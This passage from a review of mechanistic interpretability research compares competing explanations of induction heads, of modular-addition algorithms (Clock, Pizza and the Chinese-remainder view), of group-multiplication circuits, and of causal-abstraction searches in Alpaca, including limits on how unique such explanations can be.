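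The experiment also helps explain what Olsson and colleagues saw. On their measure, the ordinary model improved suddenly, while the Hapax model seemed to get worse. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the difference between the models was no longer statistically significant. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs strongly affect whether induction heads form. Repeated text thus helps the heads form, and better prediction of it accounts for much of the improvement that Olsson and colleagues measured.

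### Results from 2026

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design and found the same split between the two measures. One was an ordinary model, one reused a block of layers within each run, and one started with four layers and grew by duplicating some of them during training. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, even for few-shot tasks, so the importance of these heads depends partly on how a model was built.

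The growing model is also an exception to the rule that training never copies and edits parts. Its twelve strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original small model, ten of them from just two of those four. The copies trained separately after each duplication. This is closer to gene duplication than fine-tuning is, because the original and its copies end up in the same model.

Other work has found limits to the schema even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared ablating the strongest induction head in small models with ablating the MLP block in the same layer. On a synthetic copying task, ablating the block hurt performance at least as much as ablating the head. In the smallest model, the score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. The usual description of two cooperating heads does not include the block. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*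 (2026), models with a built-in copying component formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied better.

Treating function-vector heads as one kind of component may also be a simplification. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates them into "writers" and "cancellers," which have opposing effects on the answer in three Pythia models.

### Misleading schema or first approximation?

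The schema arguably misled researchers. It offered a convenient score and an appealing explanation of in-context learning, which was poorly understood. Researchers then used ablation studies to credit induction heads with effects that probably came from function-vector heads, and surveys repeated the larger claim without its qualifications. A researcher who looked only for matching and copying had little reason to look for a head that represents the task.

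On the other hand, Olsson and colleagues had labelled the claim as preliminary and identified its weakest point. Critics could use their score to test the claim, and the schema led Feucht's and Yang's teams to new kinds of head. Induction heads also exist and copy text, whereas nobody ever found X. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating induction heads reduced two models to guessing on synthetic sequences and severely impaired a third.

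The schema seems better described as a first approximation, though the claim that it explained most in-context learning did mislead people about few-shot tasks. The nearest parallel in biology is ribosomal RNA, a real component that biologists mistook for the messenger. In both cases, researchers corrected the error by separating things that normally occur together. Yin and Steinhardt separated induction heads from the function-vector heads that resemble them, and Şahin and colleagues separated copying from learning by example.

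The verdict also depends on how broadly one defines induction. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between heads' symbolic induction scores and their measured contributions to function vectors, and concluded that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads were essentially the same. If so, Yin and Steinhardt's results count against token induction but could support a more abstract version of the schema.

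*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent on ABA and from 11 to 89 per cent on ABB. If the vector supplies what symbolic induction heads normally produce, ablating those heads should not lower accuracy. With the heads ablated, accuracy stayed at 89 per cent on ABB but fell to 65 per cent on ABA, so the vector fully replaced them on ABB but only partly on ABA.

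The symbolic version of the schema can be refuted because it requires one group of heads to predict a variable and another to look up its value. It did not hold in Li and Webb's small transformers, which solved the task without either group. By contrast, a schema that counts any use of earlier context as induction would be almost impossible to refute.

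## Modular addition and group multiplication: one schema, several rival algorithms

Small networks that do arithmetic are a good place to test what happens when researchers reuse a schema, because they have few possible inputs, each with a known answer. The most studied task is modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number p as a clock does at twelve. On a clock, ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 sums, so researchers can run the network on all of them. One team worked out an algorithm for this task in early 2023, and others soon applied it to new networks and a much wider family of tasks. By the end of that year, two more teams had proposed different algorithms for networks that the original schema seemed to fit.

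### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo p = 113. The network memorised these quickly but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it began to answer them correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

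The trained network treats numbers as angles. It places the numbers around a circle, and each step of 1 turns by an angle w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, wa and wb.
2. Combine them to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
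3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and add up its scores over several frequencies.

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

Suppose p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which wraps around to 1. The scores for the first two frequencies are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
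| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while wrong answers score high at some frequencies and low at others. The right answer leads the closest wrong answer by 0.38 with k = 1 alone and by 1.60 with both frequencies. Extra frequencies matter more when p is larger. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies.

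A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, but keeping only those five reduced its loss, a measure of its error, by 70 per cent.

According to the author notes, Tom Lieberum noticed early on that activity inside the network was surprisingly periodic, and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights. The search therefore seems to have started from a clue rather than a schema. A periodic response suggests rotation, roughly as a protein's strong bonds suggested a high-energy intermediate.

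Knowing the algorithm let the team separate its contribution from that of memorised answers and track both during training. The rotation circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the sudden improvement, which came as training removed the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reused the algorithm to separate the circuits that generalise from those that memorise.

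### Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and asked whether other networks learn it too. They trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that it always weighted both numbers equally. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, so someone who checked only for circles would have concluded that both used the Clock.

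The network with fixed attention used another algorithm, which the team called the Pizza. It takes the midpoint of a and b, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle, because the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers lies close to the centre, where all the slices meet. With p = 7 and k = 1, three sums that all equal 1 get different scores for the right answer:

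| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Adding frequencies also helps here. On the circle for k = 2, the numbers 2 and 6 are neighbours, and the right answer scores 0.90.

The difference between a and b therefore separates the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how much it matters with what they called distance irrelevance:

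distance irrelevance = average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same a − b ÷ spread among all pairs

The ratio is low if the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. A second measure is how similarly the logits respond to small changes in a and b. The two responses should match in the Pizza. They generally differ in the Clock, because it multiplies the inputs and the effect of changing one therefore depends on the other. The similarity was 99.37 per cent with fixed attention and 33.36 per cent with ordinary attention.

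Finally, they kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Goodness of fit can therefore mislead, since a wrong formula that explains three-quarters of the variation could easily be mistaken for an approximately right one.

The algorithms also need different operations. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy for the ReLU units in an MLP block. A ReLU unit keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The midpoint's angle is half the angle of a + b, and the network can double it using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues found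 a more complicated version of this calculation in the weights of a related network.

The entities in a network limit its activities, as they do in a cell. Knowing that a network's attention was fixed would have given researchers reason to doubt that it multiplied its inputs, even before they measured its logits.

### When researchers assume the Clock

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention they kept and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention. Some networks may combine the two, using the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. In a network that ended up with the Clock, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

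Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers met the team's strict standard for circular arrangements, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The team left these for future work, so the catalogue of algorithms was incomplete even for this simple task.

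Later researchers have nevertheless used the Clock as a starting assumption. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), which studies more complicated modular arithmetic, notes that networks without attention can use other algorithms but assumes the trigonometric one because its own transformer has attention. This is a sensible first guess, but attention doesn't guarantee that algorithm. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a very wide transformer with ordinary attention that met their definition of the Pizza.

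Researchers have also applied the schema to less similar networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies Nanda and colleagues' analysis to a model that adds numbers presented as images. It reports that the model encodes the images as periodic features and combines them with the same trigonometric identities. The researchers knew from the schema which quantities to look for in an otherwise unfamiliar model.

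*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the schema to design modifications that restrict a network's geometry or make it treat the two inputs interchangeably. These were expected to let the network skip the long memorisation phase. The study also tried modular multiplication, which has the same structure as modular addition. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents, which wrap around at 6. For example, 2 × 6 wraps around to 5, which in powers of 3 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵.

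### From rotations to shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had meanwhile generalised the schema to networks trained to combine the elements of a group. A group is, roughly, a set of operations in which doing one after another gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The rotations of a dial with 113 positions form a group, equivalent to addition with p = 113. The 120 possible shuffles of five objects form another. Their order matters, because cutting a pack and then swapping the top two cards usually gives a different result from swapping first.

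Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), a grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use these matrices:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined operation.
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's main diagonal. Here c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c.

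If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels ab and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score. The new schema has the same three roles as the old one but doesn't require a circle.

According to the acknowledgements, Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw the connection between representations and shuffles during a conversation at a party, and Marks contributed the core of the algorithm. Few cases of someone making a schema more abstract are this well documented. The team then gathered mostly the same kinds of evidence that Nanda and colleagues had collected for modular addition.

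In the team's main network, trained on shuffles of five objects, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits and nearly all of the input weights. Ablating the part of the activity corresponding to ρ(ab) in the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The team found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups, with and without attention.

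They concluded that all these networks used algorithms from one family, but that the specific algorithms varied from network to network. Across 50 networks trained on shuffles of five objects, both the representations learned and their number varied. A researcher could therefore use the schema to predict what kinds of circuit to expect, but not which ones a particular network had learned.

The evidence was weakest for the second step. Chughtai and colleagues worked out explicitly how the neurons multiply for the simplest representation, in which every matrix is 1 or −1. For the larger matrices, they relied mainly on showing that the inputs and the product were present and that the product mattered, so the activity that turns the inputs into the product was not yet well explained.

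### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiments on shuffles and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the simplest case, and proposed instead that it sorts shuffles into sets called cosets.

A pack of three cards has six possible shuffles. Two of them, doing nothing and swapping the bottom two cards, leave the top card in place. These two form a subgroup, a smaller group within the group of six, because combining them never moves the top card. Following each of them with the same shuffle, one that sends the top card to the middle, gives the two shuffles that send the top card to the middle. Those two form a coset of the subgroup. The two shuffles that send the top card to the bottom form another coset.

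Cosets allow a network to combine two shuffles one fact at a time. If the first shuffle sends the top card to the middle, and the second sends the middle card to the bottom, then together they send the top card to the bottom. It doesn't matter what happens to the other cards. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

| Position | If the first shuffle sends the top card here | If the second shuffle sends the card here to the bottom |
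|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −2 | 2 |

The numbers add up to zero exactly when the two positions match, meaning the top card ends up at the bottom. A ReLU unit also turns a total of −2 or −4 into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Nine checks of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, identify every shuffle of three cards. For five objects there are 25, and Stander and colleagues found that the network uses these and others based on some other subgroups.

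They first noticed, as Chughtai and colleagues had, that the network's activity was concentrated on particular representations. They had not set out to find cosets, and saw them only when they plotted the inputs to a neuron's ReLU, which were nearly constant on each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. They then searched all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five objects, and all 1,455 for six objects, for the one that best matched each neuron. The representation schema helped them find the rival coset explanation by providing the mathematical tools and the first clue.

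### Evidence that fits both accounts

The three cards also show why much of the earlier evidence could not distinguish between representations and cosets. Each shuffle corresponds to a three-by-three matrix, with a 1 wherever the shuffle sends a card from one position to another and a 0 everywhere else. The trace of this matrix is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place. The trace for abc⁻¹ is therefore the number of cards that ab and c send to the same position. A network that counts these matches gets the same score as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace.

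The nine facts in the coset account are also the nine entries of the grid. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix for ab from the network's activity almost perfectly, but they could have done so even if the network never multiplied matrices. The matrices in their main representation are smaller than such grids but carry the same information.

Stander and colleagues went through the evidence and looked for predictions that differed:

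| Finding | Representation account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| The logits follow the traces of a few representations | Expected | Expected, because shared cosets give a similar count |
| Ablating the parts identified by the account ruins performance | Expected | Expected |
| The inputs to most ReLU units are nearly constant on cosets | Not expected | Expected |
| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value improves performance | Not expected | Expected |

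The last test is the most persuasive because only one account gives a reason for the change it makes to the network. If a neuron distinguishes zero from everything else, an absolute value suits it better than an ordinary ReLU, which outputs zero for negative totals too. When the team replaced the ReLU with an absolute value in 128 networks, average accuracy was 100 per cent and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of only the first shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, as expected from that account, while reversing both signs left it unchanged.

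Both disputes were about the same step. The Clock and its generalisation require the network to multiply, and researchers had applied them to networks whose main nonlinear parts were ReLU units. The Pizza and the coset circuit use absolute values instead. The original schema correctly identified the result of this step, so researchers could easily overlook that ReLU units might compute it differently.

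The coset account has less independent support than readers may infer from the table, because Stander and colleagues compiled the comparison themselves. They say it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged. The groups did cooperate, though, and Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

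### The corners of a tetrahedron

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. For shuffles of four objects, one representation consists of rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, so each matrix carries corners to corners. The network learns a set of such corners, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of them. For five objects, the main example has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions, and therefore 25 pairs.

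This makes it easier to see how the earlier accounts are related. A matrix describes how the whole tetrahedron moves, whereas a coset of the kind in the card example describes where one corner goes. For inputs x and y, each circuit of this kind gives a candidate answer z the score

score(z) = −Σ ReLU(v · (b − b′)) × (b · Mb′), summed over all pairs of corners b and b′

where v is a fixed vector and M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If z is right, M leaves every corner where it is. The product b · Mb′ is then largest when b and b′ are the same corner, but the ReLU term for those pairs is zero, so they cost nothing. If z is wrong, M moves some corners onto others, and the largest products can fall on pairs that do count against it. For certain representations, including this one for five objects, Wu and colleagues proved that the right answer always scores highest.

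Their account resolved the dispute by describing the weights in more detail than either earlier account. The extra detail shows why researchers found signs of both matrices and cosets.

### Using a proof to test an explanation

Wu and colleagues also tested explanations with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. They wanted a test that did not depend on people judging whether an explanation looked convincing.

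The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences could reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by as much as 6, the program cannot count that question as correct, even if the real network answers it correctly.

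The accuracy that the program guarantees must never exceed the network's actual accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation can therefore only produce a low guarantee or a slow program. For shuffles of five objects, one can check all 14,400 pairs of inputs directly, so the guarantee has little practical use. Its value is as a measure of understanding, because a good explanation should let the program skip some of the work. Here the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the idealised network treats every pair of inputs in essentially the same way.

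The program based on ρ-sets ran three times faster than checking every pair, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone in less time than checking every pair takes.

This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for those 45 per cent. For the rest, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right while small irregularities in the weights add up to a large possible error. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identified the accumulation of such errors as a major obstacle even in simpler networks. The failure of the earlier explanations is weaker evidence than a success would have been, because it depends partly on how cleverly someone turned them into programs, and here the proponents of the new explanation did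 that.

A guarantee of accuracy does not directly test every step of an explanation. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the explanation with the network after each step, testing the step both alone and combined with all the steps before it. Errors that are harmless alone can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the whole sequence could be wrong up to half the time.

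They observe that Nanda and colleagues tested individual steps of the rotation algorithm but gave no evidence about the steps in combination. They ran the missing checks on a modular addition network and report that the interpretation passed. The Pizza algorithm therefore limits how far researchers can extend the original explanation without retesting it, but does not discredit it for the kind of network it was developed on.

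### Would a more abstract schema help?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In its exact form, the theorem says that certain remainders, each of which narrows down the possibilities, together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

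The numbers that share a remainder form a coset. Addition modulo a prime p has no useful cosets, so the network uses approximate ones. With p = 59 and a frequency of 15, for example, a wave peaks every 59/15, or about 3.93, steps, so a neuron with this frequency that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to numbers four steps away. Groups of neurons with different frequencies each boost a different set of answers, and the right answer is the one they all boost. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, as well as in a Clock network.

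The abstract algorithm explains why the Clock and the Pizza looked so similar, and it gives researchers a better starting point for a new network than the Clock alone. It also connects modular addition with the coset circuits for shuffles. But it reconciles the Clock and the Pizza by describing only the factor they share, cos(w(a + b − c)), and omits the factor that distinguishes them, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Someone who knew only the abstract algorithm would have no reason to expect that a network might do worse on 2 + 6 than on 4 + 4.

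Slater and Mitchell could similarly have agreed that respiration stores energy in some form that later drives ATP synthesis. They would have been right, but biochemists still would not have known whether to purify a compound or measure a proton gradient.

Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that whether two networks use "the same algorithm" has no sensible answer until researchers choose how much detail to include in describing the algorithm. They tested a way of comparing networks without first describing their algorithms, using transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four solutions based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between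 the sorting and counting solutions.

A graded measure like this suits the Clock and the Pizza better than calling them the same or different, because they share their first step and most of their scoring formula but combine the inputs differently. A researcher who takes the shared parts as a schema still has to find out how a particular network combines the inputs. Zhong and colleagues' tests are a quick way to start.

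## Starting from a hypothesized algorithm: the price-tagging task in Alpaca

The researchers who studied modular addition and card shuffles looked inside their networks first and argued about the algorithms afterwards. One can also start by writing down a complete algorithm, then search the network for parts that play the roles of its variables. This is the purest form of schema instantiation. The algorithm must come first, because the search program cannot run without it.

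Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, searched this way in Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the tetrahedron study.) They gave Alpaca a price and a price range and asked whether the price fell inside the range. They wrote down four algorithms that could solve the task and tested each against the network.

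### Swapping one variable

The search is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing that part affects the network's answer in the same way as changing the variable affects the algorithm's answer. Comparing answers alone is not enough, because many algorithms can give the same answers to every question but different answers when a variable is changed partway through the computation.

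*Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates this with a small network whose weights were chosen by hand to implement a known algorithm. Even in this case, looking at the weights doesn't show whether the network implements the algorithm. The network and the algorithm correspond because they respond in the same way to interventions.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the algorithm on two inputs, the base and the source, and replace one variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. They make the corresponding replacement in the network and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used such swaps on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and noted that there were far too many hypotheses to test them all.

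Wu and colleagues give an example in which the base prompt asks whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source prompt asks whether $9.50 is between $3.50 and $8.50. The answer to both is no. Suppose the algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and then whether it is below the upper limit. The lower check fails in the base run and passes in the source run. If the researchers copy the result of the lower check from the source run into the base run, the lower check now passes. The upper check passes too, because $1.50 is less than $7.50, so the algorithm answers yes.

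If Alpaca stores the result of the lower check somewhere, copying that part of its activity from the source to the base should make it say yes as well, even though neither prompt would produce a yes by itself. The score for a whole set of swaps is

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree ÷ all swaps

### Four ways to check a price

The four candidates all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish them:

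- Left Boundary has one variable, which records whether the price is above the lower limit. The algorithm checks the upper limit when it produces the answer.
- Left and Right Boundary has a separate variable for each limit.
- Mid-point Distance finds the middle of the range and says yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width.
- Bracket Identity stores the whole range as one variable and compares the price with it.

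Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues used only price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many errors on other ranges. They had also tried other models and kinds of reasoning task, but mostly struggled to find a task that required intermediate steps and that the models could do well. A simple schema therefore had a good chance of fitting the price task.

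### Learning where the variables are

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons could miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. The program rotates the network's activity, swaps some of the new coordinates, and rotates the result back:

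h′ = R⁻¹(m ∘ R·h_source + (1 − m) ∘ R·h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the activity at one token and layer for the two prompts, R is the rotation, and m is a list of ones and zeros that selects which coordinates to copy. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The program adjusts R to make the swaps produce the algorithm's predicted answers as often as possible, and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

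In earlier versions of DAS, researchers had to try different numbers of coordinates one by one. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns this number too. In Alpaca, R contains 16.8 million numbers. They trained R on 20,000 examples for each alignment, which took about an hour and a half. They searched seven layers at every token from the start of the price to the end of the prompt. When the search succeeded, a variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates.

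The table shows each algorithm's prediction for the swap described above, its best score on new examples, and the score a random rotation would achieve.

| Algorithm | Answer after the swap | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Yes | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and Right Boundary | Yes for the lower check, no for the upper | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point Distance | No | 70% | about 60% |
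| Bracket Identity | No | 72% | about 60% |

The two boundary algorithms did much better than the others. They are compatible, since Left Boundary is the other boundary algorithm with the upper check left unspecified. The best matches for both were around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later at the last token before the answer.

The failures are harder to interpret. The range comes before the price in the prompt, and the search did not cover the tokens that state the range. Bracket Identity's low score is evidence that Alpaca doesn't carry the range forward as a single variable, but Alpaca must still represent the range somewhere. The boundary variables may also be easier for the search to find because they are yes-or-no values, whereas the midpoint and the range are amounts of money.

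Wu and colleagues accept that a failed search does not prove a variable is missing, since the network might encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Biochemists could explain away failures to find X in the same way. But Wu and colleagues were in a better position because the same program had found other variables at the same tokens, which showed the method could work there.

A part of a network can pass every swap for a role and still contain something simpler than the role's name suggests. In an earlier experiment, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reported a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the matching activity could be broken down into parts that represented the identities of the words. This was not true of a variable for whether two things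 were equal.

### New prompts and an untrained model

The program learned R by training on the predicted answers, so R might control Alpaca's output without isolating a variable that Alpaca uses. Wu and colleagues tested this by training one rotation only on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49, then testing it on prompts with the range $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 94 per cent on the first range and 95 per cent on the second. A part that recorded only whether the price was above $5.49 would have failed on the second range.

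They also put irrelevant sentences in front of the prompt, such as "Badgers brew the finest coffee". In another test, they had Alpaca answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. Accuracy for Left and Right Boundary was 83 per cent in both cases, slightly below the original 86. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca normally got wrong, the swaps still agreed with the algorithm 71 per cent of the time. Alpaca may have been making the same checks on these questions and narrowly missing the right answer.

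As a further control, they ran the search on the first layer of a network with random weights and the same architecture as LLaMA, the model Alpaca is based on. This network could not do the task. Depending on the token, the search scored between 0 and 69 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for always giving the most common answer. The search could even find activity that made the network favour the words "dog" and "give" instead of yes and no. However, the random network's score fell to zero on every test with changed prompts, so these tests separated it from Alpaca much more clearly than the original score did.

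### When any algorithm fits

A rotation is a fairly simple way of translating between a network and an algorithm. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the translation, or map, to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The result covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, which are the ones researchers use. It makes five assumptions:

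1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. In every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a complex enough map can calculate what value the algorithm's variable should have. If every possible answer can be produced by some activity in that layer, the map can also supply activity that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The network does not have to compute the variable. Sutter and colleagues compare such a map to an extreme form of overfitting. They consider the first four assumptions reasonable for real networks,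 though they note that the third can fail in theory.

They then showed that a program can learn such maps in practice. Their test used the indirect object task and an algorithm whose single variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used a small reversible neural network as the map instead of a rotation. With this map, untrained Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem does not cover this result, because a model with random weights does not solve the task.

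Another algorithm did not fit so easily. In an experiment with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first input stayed at about 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a program may not be able to find it.

The theorem does not apply directly to Alpaca, because Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations, and two of their candidates did poorly. But a rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers still has a lot of freedom. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps, which include rotations, sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task. In Alpaca, Left Boundary scored 90 per cent, while the model itself was right 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues say this is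 because a swap can put the model in a better state, but the map may have contributed too.

Researchers also disagree about whether swaps use the network's normal route. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that distributed alignment search can activate a dormant pathway that affects the answer only because of the intervention. Members of Wu's team replied that the explanation could still be used to predict and control the model. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't show what the network normally does. Jagendorf and Uribe's experiment with an artificial proton gradient had the same limitation.

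### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, making it small enough to search exhaustively. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

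They first looked for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted these circuits as logic gates and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. Next, they started from the algorithm instead, as Wu and colleagues had done. They tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to groups of neurons that held up under every swap, including some for each candidate.

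These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as two explanations when it appears in two places. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, so few swaps could have distinguished the algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

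However, larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results don't show that language models are equally ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale to show why.

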